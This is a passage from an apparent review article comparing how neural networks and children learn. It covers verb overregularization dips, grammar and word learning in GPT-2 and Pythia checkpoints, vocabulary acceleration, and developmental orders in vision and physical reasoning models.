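Critics still see differences between networks and children. In 2023, Kodner and colleagues concluded from several studies that networks still depend too much on frequency, often fail to show a dip in performance where children do, and give regular verbs irregular forms too readily. Beser (2021), in *Falling Through the Gaps*, found the same overuse of irregular forms in transformers and in the older type of network that Kirov and Cotterell used. When tested on new irregular verbs, the older network applied the regular ending 96.3 percent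 of the time and the transformer 92.6 percent. Beser attributes the remaining cases to analogies with similar-sounding verbs, which adults also make but children generally do not. Beser tested these networks after training, so the results show which errors remained but not whether performance dipped during training.

Some linguists have argued that German speakers treat the plural ending "-s" as the default for new words, even though only about 4 percent of German nouns take it. If they are right, learners can overapply a pattern that most words do not follow, and a network that favours the most common pattern could not explain this. Beser notes that more recent studies found speakers using more common endings on new words too, so the German evidence is less decisive than it once seemed.

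### A dip without a change in the data

Sabatelli (2026), in *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, used a task without words to test whether a network can get worse on exceptions while its training data stay the same. The network had to learn a curve that followed a regular pattern, sin(2πx), for most inputs x between 0 and 1. The exceptions were inputs between 0.55 and 0.70, where the correct answer was sin(2πx) + 0.8.

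The network had two hidden layers of 128 tanh units and trained on 256 examples for 1,200 passes. About 15 percent of the examples were exceptions, which were present from the start. Sabatelli repeated each experiment 20 times with different random seeds. Sabatelli tracked the network's progress with the exception offset, which is the network's answer minus the regular answer, averaged over inputs from 0.58 to 0.67. An offset of 0 means the network gives the regular answer for the exceptions, and 0.8 means it has learned them correctly.

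The error on the exceptions first fell by a factor of about 1.5 to 2, then rose several-fold while the error on regular inputs kept falling, and finally fell again. When the error on the exceptions rose, the average offset dropped from about 0.65 to 0.43, so the network's answers were moving towards the regular pattern and not just becoming erratic. The offset later rose to nearly 0.8.

The depth of the dip depended on how common the exceptions were. Sabatelli varied the share of exceptions in the training examples from 2.5 to 40 percent without changing the total number of examples. At 2.5 percent, or about six examples, the offset rose above 0.5, then fell by about 0.5 before recovering. At 30 percent the dip was slight, and at 40 percent it almost disappeared.

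Sabatelli then replaced the sine curve with three other regular patterns. Two also produced dips, and in one the offset fell from 0.768 to 0.412. With the third, which combined a cubic curve with a faster wave, the offset approached 0.8 with almost no dip (0.005). Sabatelli leaves open which properties of a problem determine whether a dip occurs.

Part of the answer may be where the network starts. An untrained network gives answers close to zero. On the inputs that Sabatelli measured, sin(2πx) averages about −0.70, so a network that answered 0 everywhere would already have an offset of 0.70 without having learned anything about the exceptions. The same calculation for the other patterns gives the following values:

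| Regular pattern | Offset if the network answers 0 everywhere | Dip in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sine | 0.70 | yes |
| Sine with a faster ripple | 0.89 | yes |
| Sine with a bump | 0.69 | yes |
| Cubic with a faster wave | −0.48 | almost none |

In the three cases with a dip, an answer of zero happens to be close to the right answer for the exceptions. As the network learns the regular curve, its answers move away from zero and so away from the exceptions. In the fourth case, the network's answers have to rise past the regular answer to reach the exceptions, so learning the regular curve moves them closer to the exceptions and causes no dip.

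The early fall in error does not prove that the network learned the exceptions, because it could achieve the same fall by matching the average of all the answers. That average is about 0.12 in the main experiment, which is very close to the average right answer for the exceptions. A simple control would be to train the same network without any exceptions. If its offset also starts near 0.65 and then falls, the early success in the main experiment is only weak evidence of learning exceptions. The recovery would still depend on the exceptions, and so would the lack of a dip when they are common.

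Marcus and colleagues found that children overregularize a verb less often the more their parents use its irregular form. Similarly, the network's dips were shallower when exceptions were common. But Sabatelli kept the number of examples fixed, so adding exceptions also meant removing regular examples. The shallower dips could therefore reflect the lower proportion of regular examples, whereas the proportion of regular verbs made no measurable difference in children. Varying the numbers of exceptions and regular examples separately would show whether the network behaves like children in both respects.

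### Why the two errors differ

"Worms have bones" is a false belief that appears and later disappears, whereas "goed" replaces a correct form that the child has already used. The two can look alike on a graph of accuracy, because a learner who knows nothing about salmon also avoids saying that they fly. In the deep linear network, the prediction for "salmon flies" starts near 0, which is correct, then becomes wrong and later correct again. But the network is right at first only because it has not yet learned which animals fly, since it also predicts nearly 0 for "canary flies". A child who says "went", by contrast, must have learned something about that verb.

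The linear theory explains the first error but not the second. It can produce only a limited kind of dip in a correct answer. Suppose a larger table, whose modes still follow the same patterns over the four items, includes a property that every item except the rose has. The shared mode contributes 0.75 to the prediction for the oak, the animal–plant mode subtracts 0.25, and the oak–rose mode adds 0.5. With very small starting weights, the prediction climbs to about 0.75, falls towards 0.5 and ends at 1. During the fall, the network loses a good guess based on the other items, not anything it had learned about the oak.

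Knowledge of a single item usually belongs to a weak mode, which the network learns last. A very common verb could have a strong mode and so be learned early. But in the theory's equations, a mode with a small initial strength only grows until it reaches its final strength, so learning a rule for other items doesn't make the network forget what it has learned about one. A nonlinear network could forget if it used the same weights for regular and irregular verbs, because changes that improve its answers for regular verbs might make its answers for irregular ones worse. Marcus and colleagues explain errors like "goed" without forgetting. In their account, a child's memory for the irregular form sometimes fails, and the child applies the rule instead. Sabatelli's network is nonlinear, but if its early success comes from answers near zero, its dip is more like the flying salmon than "goed".

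Temporary errors also make it harder to tell when a learner has acquired a concept. An untrained network passes "salmon do not fly" immediately, so a first pass does not show when the concept was acquired. A better test would require the learner to answer differently for the canary and the salmon, and to keep doing so at later checkpoints. The same precaution applies to tests of whether a model can track someone's false belief, where performance can also dip.

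### Looking for the errors in large language models

Large language models show something like an illusory correlation during training. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2023) examined checkpoints of Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion weights. Early in training, all the models learned to give a higher probability to grammatical text with hallucinated content. The small models stopped at that point, while the larger ones eventually learned to give such text a lower probability.

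This fits the idea that a model learns broad patterns before the details that correct them, and it suggests that a small model may never get past the error. But learning grammar makes any fluent sentence more likely, whether true or false. To detect a false belief that worms have bones, researchers would have to compare the probability of "bones" after different subjects at each checkpoint. If the model temporarily held that belief, the probability after "worms have" should rise together with the probability after "dogs have" and then fall, while the probability after "oaks have" should fall sooner. If all three rose together, the model might just have learned that "bones" is a common word.

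In this respect, a language model's training is between a child's experience and the linear network's training. Writers rarely state that worms lack bones. But whenever another word follows "worms have", training slightly lowers the probability of "bones" in that context. This gives the model indirect evidence that worms lack bones, which a child may not get.

Overregularization is harder to test for. For a language model, "went" is usually a single token, whereas "goed" requires at least two. A model may prefer "went" early in training merely because it is a common token, not because it has learned the past tense of "go". The usual tests of grammar do not separate these possibilities well. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023) points out that such tests mix vocabulary a learner must memorise, including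 irregular forms, with grammatical patterns it must generalise. An overall score can therefore keep rising while accuracy on irregular forms falls.

Averages can also hide dips that happen at different times. If each of 100 verbs went wrong for a twentieth of the training, and these periods were spread evenly, the average accuracy would never fall by more than about five percentage points. Kirov and Cotterell saw the oscillations only because they followed individual verbs. Checkpoints also have to be close together. For most of their training, the Pythia models have one checkpoint every 1,000 steps, or about every 2 billion tokens, and a model could lose and relearn the past tense of a verb between two of them.

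## Words and grammar in children and language models

Language allows the most direct comparison between children and networks. Psychologists know roughly when children start to use several hundred words and a few kinds of sentence, and researchers can test a model's checkpoints on the same words and sentences. But children and networks both get more practice with common words and sentences than with rare ones, so they could learn in a similar order just because both learn common things first.

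### The first direct test of grammar

Evanson and colleagues compared GPT-2 with Hebrew-speaking children, using a 2021 study by Naama Friedmann and colleagues. Friedmann's team recorded about 150 utterances from each child at home and counted a structure as learned if the child used it at all. They sorted 11 structures into three stages. Children begin to produce simple sentences at about 12 months, questions at about 30 months, and sentences with a clause inside them, such as "The boy that I saw sang", at about 42 months.

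The models took 96 tests from three existing collections. Each test had hundreds or thousands of sentence pairs. By the end of training, all 48 models scored above chance on 64 of the tests. A larger GPT-2 trained on about 200 times as much text scored above chance on 93. Many of the failures therefore probably occurred because the models were too small or had too little training text.

To compare the order in which the models learned, the researchers ranked the 64 tests for each model by the step at which it reached 90 percent of its final accuracy. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.74, higher than in any of 1,000 random reshufflings.

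They also sorted the tests into early, middle and late groups, which differed in how fast they improved, not in when they started.

The three tests that matched the children's structures all measured whether the model chose a verb that agreed with its subject. A child who says "The boy that I saw sang" has produced a relative clause, whereas a model only has to choose between two verb forms. In relative clauses, the small models relied on the nearest noun to choose the verb. The larger GPT-2 was right more than 75 percent of the time even when the nearest noun was misleading, so this kind of network can learn the structure from enough text.

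The order also depends on the definition of "learned". By the 55 percent accuracy threshold that the researchers used for the comparison with children, agreement in simple sentences came first. When they instead counted a skill as learned at 90 percent of its final accuracy, agreement in simple sentences was among the last of the 64, and a test of long-distance questions was among the first. Evanson and colleagues suspect that the second criterion places tests early if the models never do well on them. A model whose accuracy ends at 56 percent only has to reach 50.4 percent, which it can do by guessing, while one that ends at 98 percent has to reach about 88. The models may therefore agree on the order partly because they all found the same tests hard. Measuring progress from 50 percent instead of from zero would reduce this problem.

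### Classes of verbs before individual verbs

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, also studied GPT-2 but found that it learned grammatical skills one after another. They mainly aimed to compare the model with two theories of how children learn language. According to the abstraction-first theory, children form general categories early and use them to learn individual words. Supporters point out that young children can understand a new verb from the structure of its sentence, and that they overextend patterns, as in "you can't happy me". According to the exemplar-first theory, children store the phrases they hear and generalise only gradually. This fits evidence that young children often use a verb only with the nouns and sentence patterns they have heard with it.

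Jian and Manning tracked the model's predictions at 450 checkpoints. One experiment compared 35 verbs of giving, such as "give" and "sell", with 36 verbs of motion, such as "go" and "walk". Both kinds can come before "to the", but a recipient, such as "family", usually follows "gave it to the", while a place, such as "airport", usually follows "went to the".

The researchers measured how much the model's predictions differed between two verbs with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

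D = ½ Σ A log₂(A/M) + ½ Σ B log₂(B/M)

Here A and B are the probabilities that the model gives each possible next word after the two verbs, M is the average of A and B, and Σ is the sum over all the words. The divergence is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if they have no word in common. Suppose the only possible words are "family" and "airport". If the model gives them 80 and 20 percent after one verb, and 20 and 80 percent after the other, the divergence is about 0.28.

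In the model, giving verbs as a group separated from motion verbs about 50 steps before verbs within a group, such as "give" and "sell", began to differ from each other. Learning verb by verb would have produced the opposite order. For two other groups, verbs like "speak" and verbs like "spray", both changes happened at the same time. Differences within each group kept growing until the end of training. The order for giving and motion verbs resembles that in the deep linear network, which separates animals from plants before it separates the canary from the salmon.

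A learner does not have to follow this order. Jian and Manning also built a simple program that counted which words occurred near each verb in the model's training text. As the program processed more text, the giving verbs first became less similar to one another, and only later became similar enough to form a group. Word counts alone therefore do not explain the model's preference for groups. Researchers still dispute whether children share this preference, so the result shows only that GPT-2 fits one theory of children better than the other, not that it learns like a child.

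The model was also trained on far more text than a child hears. This may have less effect on what a model can learn than on how it learns it. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) found in *BabyLM's First Constructions* that models trained on an amount of text closer to what a child hears still represented many grammatical constructions, including some that look the same on the surface.

### All at once or one after another

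Jian and Manning found that their model's abilities emerged at three separate points in training. Within the first 100 steps, the model began to distinguish verbs that need an object ("astounded") from verbs that don't ("fallen"). It began to separate groups such as giving and motion verbs after step 100, and to handle relative clauses around step 1,000 or later. The order was the same in three training runs. The relevant divergence stayed close to zero until each ability emerged. In Evanson's models, by contrast, almost all the skills seemed to improve from the start.

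The two measures respond to different changes in a model. A model can improve on many agreement tests at once by learning that a verb usually matches the nearest noun. Divergence rises only when the model starts to use the specific difference between two contexts, such as whether the verb was "give" or "go".

Accuracy can also make it hard to tell when learning begins, because it may fall before it rises. Early in training, Evanson's models favoured plural verbs, so their accuracy rose sharply on sentences that needed a plural verb and fell on those that needed a singular one. Jian and Manning chose divergence partly because it cannot fall below zero, so any lasting increase means that the model has begun to treat the two contexts differently.

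But for relative clauses, they set the onset at the step after which the divergence stayed at least 0.01 above its average over the first 30 steps, so they could easily have missed smaller increases. Skills that seem to appear one after another may all be growing from the first step, as in a deep linear network, in which case both studies could be right. Plotting the divergence on a logarithmic scale would help show whether it was already growing before the apparent onset.

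According to some theories of child language, children need simpler structures to learn complex ones. Jian and Manning note that the order they found is consistent with this, but a direct test would be to remove most examples of a simpler structure from the training text and see whether the model takes longer to learn the complex one.

### Frequency or complexity

Like Evanson and colleagues, Jian and Manning warn that the order they found could come from how common the structures are rather than how complex they are.

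One of Jian and Manning's results suggests that complexity does not fully explain the order of learning. The model learned relative clauses with verbs like "speak" at a median of step 950, but those with verbs like "give" only at step 1,900. The grammatical structure was the same, so the difference must have come from the verbs or how often they occur.

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) offers more direct evidence about frequency. It compares how the Pythia models handle embedded questions, such as "I know what she bought", and pseudo-clefts, such as "What she bought was a car". In both, the model has to connect "what" with the missing object of "bought". Embedded questions are about 15 times as common as pseudo-clefts in a sample of English web text. The researchers copied internal activity from one sentence to another and measured how much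 this changed the model's predictions. The model eventually handled both constructions in much the same way, but the effect was close to its final strength by training step 4,000 for embedded questions and still below its final strength at step 10,000 for pseudo-clefts.

The number of examples a model needs varies between constructions. Evanson and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned rarer constructions later but from fewer examples, perhaps because the models transferred some of what they had learned from common constructions.

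The distance between words may matter too. Chang and Bergen found that language models first predict words according to their overall frequency, then rely mainly on neighbouring words, and only later use the wider context. Jian and Manning's three skills fit this progression. The model needs only the previous word to tell whether an object should follow "astounded", but it needs information from several words back to predict a recipient after "gave it to the". A relative clause can require it to connect words that are even further apart. The order could therefore reflect how much context each skill requires, rather than how abstract the skill is.

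The order in which a model's abilities develop can also depend partly on the kind of text it is trained on. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) compares models trained on speech to children, conversation between adults, and written text. Throughout training, knowledge of verb meanings was furthest ahead of grammar in the models trained on speech to children. Models trained on adult conversation began with a similar lead for meaning, but their grammar later caught up somewhat. With written text, meaning and grammar developed more closely together. The result depends on how the researchers measured grammar, and the three kinds of text differ in many ways besides the frequency of constructions.

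### The first words

Children's first words include "mommy", "ball", "hi" and "woof", while "if", "each" and "would" come late. The first words that Chang and Bergen's networks learned to predict include "the", "and", "of" and "with", and the last include "giraffe", "popsicle" and "kitty".

Chang and Bergen compared how five properties of a word affect the age at which children say it and the training step at which a network learns it. They tested GPT-2, BERT (which predicts a missing word from the words on both sides) and two LSTMs, an older type of network. The table shows the effect of each property after accounting for the others.

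| Property | Children | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | common words earlier | common words earlier, with a much stronger effect |
| Length of the sentences a word occurs in | words in short sentences earlier | the same in three of the four |
| Length of the word | short words earlier | long words earlier |
| Concreteness | concrete words earlier | no clear effect |
| Word class | nouns first, function words such as "if" last | verbs and adjectives before nouns and function words in two, no clear effect in the other two |

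Some of these differences have plausible explanations outside the learning process. Short words are easier to say, which does not matter to a network. They also tend to have more meanings, so a network may need more examples to predict them. Concrete nouns often name things that a child can see and touch, while these networks had only text.

The training texts also differed from what children hear. The networks learned from books and Wikipedia, which averaged about 15 words or word pieces per sentence, compared with fewer than five in recordings of speech to children. Words like "kitty" are presumably much rarer in Wikipedia than in speech to children. The frequencies of the test words in the two kinds of language correlated at only 0.78.

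Frequency by itself explains very little of when children learn words if all word classes are analyzed together. Function words are among the most common words in English, but children say them late, which hides the effect of frequency within other classes. *From Exposure to Expectation* covers only nouns, using 225 that Spanish-speaking children typically learn between 16 and 30 months. Nouns that were more frequent in speech to children tended to have an earlier age of acquisition (a correlation of −0.59). Frequency and word length together explained 37.5 percent of the variation in that age.

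### What models add to frequency

If a model captures something about how children learn words, it should help predict when they learn them, even after accounting for word frequency. The Spanish study tested this with three fully trained language models. It measured how surprising each noun was at the end of the sentence "la mamá cogió el…" ("mom picked up the…") and in up to ten sentences that adults had said to children. Children tended to learn the more surprising nouns later, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.31. But after accounting for frequency and word length, none of the six measures explained more than an additional 1.1 percent of the variation in age of acquisition.

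One of the models predicted how long 45 Chilean adults looked at each word while reading, beyond the effects of frequency and word length, even when it had only the previous three words as context. The models were therefore not simply bad at Spanish. Surprisal can be a good measure of how hard a familiar word is to process without reliably predicting when a child learns it.

These were fully trained models, but the order in which a model learns words might fit children better. A trained model's surprisal is a poor substitute for that order. In Chang and Bergen's networks, final surprisal and learning order correlated at around 0.9, but only at 0.22 to 0.46 after the researchers removed the effect of word frequency. This may be one reason why studies disagree. *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt, 2025) reports that an earlier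 study, which found that surprisal helped predict when children learn words, measured surprisal at the end of training.

Ficarra and colleagues also considered whether surprisal is too narrow a measure of word learning. A model that assigned "dog" a high probability in every context would have low surprisal whenever the word occurred, even though it had not learned where the word doesn't belong. They used nine measures, some based on contexts where the word would be wrong and some on comparisons with a much larger model. They trained GPT-2 models on three collections, including 29 million tokens from recordings of speech to children, and compared the order in which the models and children learned 305 words. None of the correlations was stronger than 0.31 in either direction. Training on speech to children did not produce the best match, but that collection was also the smallest, so the researchers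 could not separate the effects of its content and size.

Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) report a more positive result in *Baby Scale*. They trained models on recordings from cameras worn by young children, and the probabilities the models gave to words correlated with when children learned them. But their main calculation used the model's probability in place of word frequency, not alongside it. Common words tend to get higher probabilities, so the correlation could come largely from frequency.

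*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, a follow-up from October 2026, kept frequency in the calculation, along with concreteness and word class. The researchers compared predictions with and without the models' learning order, using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that falls with a closer fit and rises with each extra predictor. They had decided in advance that adding the learning order would count as an improvement only if it lowered the score by more than 2, but it raised the score by 0.66.

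The remaining correlation between the two orders was −0.085, with an interval from −0.154 to −0.015. If anything, the words that the models learned later were ones that children learned slightly earlier, but the correlation accounts for less than 1 percent of the remaining variation.

The same researchers also tested whether models could predict individual children's vocabularies, using 65 vocabulary reports on 20 children. Models trained on recordings of a child's own surroundings were slightly better at distinguishing the words that child said from those the child did not. Word frequencies alone gave a slightly larger advantage, and the models' advantage reversed after the researchers controlled for frequency. The models' initial advantage therefore mostly reflected which words were common around each child, not how that child was developing.

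After controlling for word frequency, the clearest similarity between children and language models is the effect of sentence length. Children and three of Chang and Bergen's four networks learned words later if those words tended to occur in longer sentences. Ficarra and colleagues found a similar effect in children and models. Long sentences may make it harder for both to work out what each word contributes. But words that occur in long sentences may also differ in other ways, so a stronger test would teach children and models the same new words in short and long sentences.

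### Why children's word learning speeds up

Children and language models learn words in different orders. Children's word learning also accelerates, while that of language models does not. Frank based this finding on five data sets of parents' reports covering ages 8 to 36 months.

Earlier models of vocabulary growth treat each word as a bucket. Every time the child hears the word, another drop falls into the bucket, and the child learns the word when it is full. Frank's model, the accelerating accumulator, lets the drops get bigger as the child gets older. The probability that a child says a word is

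P = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

where δ is the difficulty of the word and θ is the child's ability. Ability grows with age:

θ(t) = ξ + κ ln(t/18) + ln H

Here t is the child's age in months, ξ is how efficiently the child learns, and H is the number of waking hours in a month, about 365. The 18 is a reference age in months. The drops stay the same size if the exponent κ is 1 and grow if it is larger.

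If a child has an even chance of saying a word at 24 months and κ is 1, the chance is 43 percent at 18 months and 56 percent at 30 months. If κ is 12, which is within the range Frank estimated for children, the chance rises from 3 percent to 94 percent over the same year. A model with constant drops predicted ages of acquisition from 5 months to 21 years, whereas the accelerating model predicted ages between 14 and 35 months, close to the range that parents report.

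Children also need to hear a word fewer times if they learn it at a later age. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" after hearing it a few times at the zoo. In the English data, this pattern was clearest for nouns. Age of acquisition accounted for 38 percent of the variation in how often children had heard a noun before learning it, but only 7 percent for verbs.

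To find comparable exponents for language models, Frank fitted an S-shaped curve to each word's surprisal as the amount of training text increased. The exponents stayed close to 1, both in models that trained repeatedly on the same text and in 180 separate models that trained on different amounts of it. Frank then fitted the same type of curve to the children's data. The typical exponents for children were between 6 and 10, even before correcting for differences between children, compared with 1.16 for the models.

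The children's exponent depends partly on counting experience from birth. If the first eight months contributed nothing to the words a child says, the child's useful experience would grow fourfold between 12 and 24 months instead of doubling. An exponent of about 6 would then produce the same increase as an exponent of 12, but it would still be far above the models' value.

Acceleration alone does not change the order of words, because a higher κ in Frank's formula only brings the ages of acquisition closer together.

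Frank suggests two kinds of cause. First, children's memory improves and they recognise words faster, so older children can take in more of each sentence. Second, children learn ways to work out what new words mean. A child who knows "cup" and sees a cup beside an unfamiliar object can guess that a new word refers to the other object. Grammar and an understanding of what the speaker intends can narrow down the meaning further.

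More speech is an unlikely cause, because four other data sets showed no clear increase in the speech children hear per hour as they get older. Frank also doubts that the order of the speech explains it. He notes that parents do not closely adjust their language to a child's level, and that ordering training text in a similar way has not helped language models. Richer interaction with adults could still contribute.

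The causes remain uncertain because Frank compared statistical models without experimentally changing how children learn. The data also cannot reliably show how fast an individual child's learning accelerates. In a test on 371 Norwegian children, allowing for acceleration greatly improved predictions of a child's next report, but giving each child a separate exponent did no better than using the average exponent, even with five earlier reports.

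Earlier modelling also casts some doubt on one form of learning to learn, in which known words make later words easier to learn. In a 2009 modelling study that Frank cites, this help changed the timing and shape of vocabulary growth, but could not make growth accelerate unless the words' difficulties already did. It could still affect the order in which children learn words. If knowing "dog" makes "puppy" easier to learn but does little for "spoon", the next word a child learns depends partly on which words the child already knows. Frank's formula cannot represent this, because it gives each word a fixed difficulty and lets a child's ability grow equally for all words.

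## Vision, number and physical reasoning

Infants judge depth, follow moving objects and look longer at impossible events months before they say their first words. Researchers can therefore compare networks with much younger children on these abilities than on language. So far, the evidence for a shared order is weaker than for grammar.

### Geometry and number in an image classifier

In *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts*, Wang and Varma (2026) trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, to sort about 1.28 million photographs into 1,000 categories. They tested it after each of its 90 passes through the photographs. The training did not involve geometry or counting, so any progress in either was a by-product of learning to recognise objects.

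The geometry test has 43 items. Each item shows six pictures, five of which share a property, such as containing parallel lines, and the task is to pick the one that lacks it. People click on a picture. For the network, the researchers compared the activity that each picture produced just before the output layer, and counted the picture least similar to the others as its choice. The human scores came from an earlier study of 400 people aged 6 to 51. Wang and Varma treated two training passes as one year of life and correlated the network's scores with people's scores at the matching ages. Over all the items, the correlation was 0.50, although people did much better than the network. It varied widely between the seven classes of concept:

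| Class | Example | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Geometrical figures | circle | 0.54 |
| Euclidean geometry | parallel lines | 0.50 |
| Metric properties | middle of a segment | 0.23 |
| Chiral figures | a shape and its mirror image | −0.01 |
| Symmetrical figures | symmetry about a vertical axis | −0.03 |
| Topology | closed and open shapes | −0.05 |
| Geometrical transformations | rotation | −0.19 |

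Wang and Varma conclude that four classes match human development: geometrical figures, Euclidean geometry, metric properties and topology. The network improved on all four, but only the correlations for geometrical figures and Euclidean geometry are clearly different from zero. On the other three classes, it performed poorly throughout and hardly improved.

The training method may explain one of these failures. The researchers flipped half of the training photographs from left to right, a common way to add variety, which teaches a network to ignore the difference between a shape and its mirror image. Wang and Varma suggest instead that the concepts the network missed may belong to children's core knowledge or require teaching. Core knowledge is unlikely to explain the failure on transformations, because children aged three to six did no better than chance on any of the eight transformation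 items.

These correlations compare learning curves, not the order of acquisition. Two learners that improve quickly at first and slowly later will correlate even if they learn concepts in different orders. The human data also start too late to show when children first learn most of the concepts, since the three- to six-year-olds already beat chance on 27 of the 43 items. The difficulty of the classes gives a better hint of a shared order. The young children beat chance on all eight Euclidean items, a class on which the network also improved. Wang and Varma had earlier found that two fully trained vision transformers did well and badly on nearly the same classes as young children, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.91. They could not find training checkpoints for these networks, so they could not test whether the networks learned the easier classes first.

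For number, Wang and Varma looked for signs of a mental number line. People take longer to choose the larger of two numbers when the numbers are close together, and they find 8 and 9 harder to compare than 1 and 2, as if they placed numbers on a line that becomes more crowded towards the high end. This line becomes more precise as children grow up. Wang and Varma showed the network pictures of one to nine items and assumed that two numbers are harder to tell apart when their pictures produce more similar activity in the network.

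The network showed no number line at the start of training, but it soon responded more similarly to numbers that were close together, and this effect grew stronger. The separate effect of the numbers' size stayed weak. In the simplest pictures every number had the same total black area, so the network could not simply measure the amount of ink. Both effects were less reliable in the most varied pictures, which included clip art. The result resembles the general trend in children, but it shows how one concept becomes more precise and provides little evidence about which of several concepts comes first.

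### Rules about falling, hidden and colliding objects

Physical reasoning allows a better test of order, because psychologists have estimated the ages at which infants learn several rules about the same kind of event. At three months, infants expect a block to stay up if it touches another block at all. At about five months, they expect it to stay up only if it rests on top. They take the amount of overlap into account at six and a half months, and the block's shape at twelve and a half months.

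Schulze Buschoff, Schulz and Binz (2023), in *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks*, used these ages as an early benchmark for networks. They tested two accounts of development. In the first, stochastic optimization, children's knowledge improves through many small, partly random corrections, much as a network's weights do. In the second, children become able to use more complex models of the world.

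The researchers trained networks to predict the next frames of computer-generated videos. Training minimised

loss = prediction error + β × complexity

The complexity term measures how far the network's internal state after each new frame is from the state it had predicted. A high β therefore forces the network to keep little information about the scene. To represent stochastic optimization, the researchers kept β at 1 and treated successive checkpoints as a child at successive ages. To represent increasing complexity, they fully trained separate networks with different values of β and treated the networks with the highest β as the youngest children.

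The test for each rule used 80 pairs of videos, with one possible and one impossible video in each pair. In one pair, a block with too little support fell in the possible video and stayed up in the impossible one. If the network had learned the rule, its prediction error should be larger for the impossible video, just as infants look longer at impossible events.

Neither sequence of networks followed the children's order. During training, the network learned three of the four support rules at roughly the same rate. Its second-best final score was on shape, the rule infants learn last. Infants learn three rules about objects passing behind screens between two and a half and three and a half months, but the network learned all three at about the same time. Lowering β made little difference for either kind of event.

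The networks also never made two errors that infants make about collisions. Infants first expect a moving object to push any other object the same distance, regardless of size. At around eight months, they also expect tall objects not to move when something hits them. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues think infants get the idea about tall objects from moving among walls and furniture, an experience the networks did not have.

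*Stochastic Gradient Descent Captures How Children Learn About Physics* (2022), by the same researchers, had reported the opposite result for support events. They fitted a straight line to the network's surprise at violations of each rule over the course of training. The slopes were 0.39 for contact, 0.26 for type of contact, 0.17 for overlap and 0.06 for shape, which is the order in which infants learn the rules. But a slope depends on both how large the surprise becomes and when it appears. A block floating in mid-air may differ more from the expected video than a badly balanced one, so the contact rule could have a steeper slope even if the network learned both rules at the same time. The 2023 study counted only which video in each pair was more surprising. This change in scoring probably explains much of the reversal.

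Other modelling choices may also affect the order. In 2019, Marcel Binz and Dominik Endres found the children's order for support and hidden objects in simpler networks, which learned from two-dimensional scenes with the right answers supplied. They limited the complexity of the networks' weights, whereas the 2023 study limited the complexity of the internal state.

Other evidence for stochastic optimisation concerns how people search rather than when they acquire concepts. In Giron and Wu's *Do humans and algorithms learn alike?* (2023), 281 people aged 5 to 55 played a game in which they looked for rewards on a grid. Their ways of generalising and exploring changed quickly in childhood and then settled, much like the settings of the best optimisation algorithm on the same task.

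### Learning from a child's own view

Schulze Buschoff and colleagues suggested training networks on what children see. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, using 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 children aged about five months to five years. Their network is given one frame and a tenth of another from a fraction of a second later, and has to predict the rest of the second frame. The researchers test what it has learned by changing its input slightly. For example, if they move a small patch of a cup, a network that treats the cup as one object should predict that the rest of the cup moves too.

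The study dated each ability to the point where the network had made 80 percent of its eventual improvement on it. The network reached this point after 4.6 percent of training for judging depth, 8.7 percent for physical reasoning, 17.4 percent for tracking motion and 69.8 percent for separating objects from their surroundings.

Aw and colleagues warn that this order partly reflects the difficulty and scoring of the tests. For example, the network judges depth by tracking points between the views from two eyes, so it needs motion tracking, yet depth appears to come first. The depth test only requires the network to pick the further of two points, and rough tracking is probably enough for that.

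The physical reasoning test is also easier than the infant experiments. It shows a hand moving one or two objects, and the network passes if its prediction is closer to the real outcome than the starting picture is. The network scored nearly 100 percent in most categories, but the test doesn't cover objects that disappear from view or separate the support rules by the age at which infants learn them. It therefore can't show whether more natural video would produce the infants' order.

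The researchers also trained networks on 132 hours of video from one child, recorded between 9 and 30 months. One network saw the clips once, in order of the child's age, with some shuffling within periods of up to a day. Its final scores were similar to those of a network that saw the clips in random order, so the order of the child's experiences made little difference for these skills. But the recordings begin at nine months, after infants have learned most of the physical rules in the 2023 study.

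### Comparisons with adult brains

Another way to look for a shared order is to track when a network begins to resemble different parts of the brain. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, took checkpoints of DINOv3, a network that learns from photographs without labels, and measured how well the activity of each predicted the brain activity of adults looking at the same pictures. The network came to resemble the first visual areas of the cortex early in training and the prefrontal cortex much later. The areas it matched last are also those that expand most between infancy and adulthood.

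The parallel is suggestive, but the brain recordings all came from adults, so they cannot show that infants' brains develop these responses in the same order. O'Doherty and colleagues found that the visual cortex of two-month-old infants already distinguishes many categories.

In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) asked whether a network needs fine categories to resemble human vision. To make broad labels, they passed photographs through an existing network and found the direction in which its activity varied most. Splitting the photographs at the median along this direction gave two classes. Adding a second direction gave four, a third gave eight, and so on up to 64. They then trained new networks from scratch to predict only these labels.

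The researchers compared networks with people and macaques by measuring how differently each responded to the two pictures in every pair, then correlating the results. They used brain scans of eight people, recordings from two macaques, and 4.7 million human judgments about which of three objects was the odd one out. Networks trained on as few as eight classes resembled higher visual areas at least as closely as networks trained on the usual 1,000. They also agreed with the human judgments better than every other network in the comparison, including much larger ones.

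Some coarse groupings failed. When Mehta and Bonner split the photographs by raw pixel values, which reflect features such as brightness, the trained networks resembled the higher visual areas less than an untrained network did. Eight classes built from three meaningful distinctions (natural or artificial, small or large, indoor or outdoor) worked well. Quinn and Johnson's earlier results with arbitrary groups also suggested that breadth alone is not enough.

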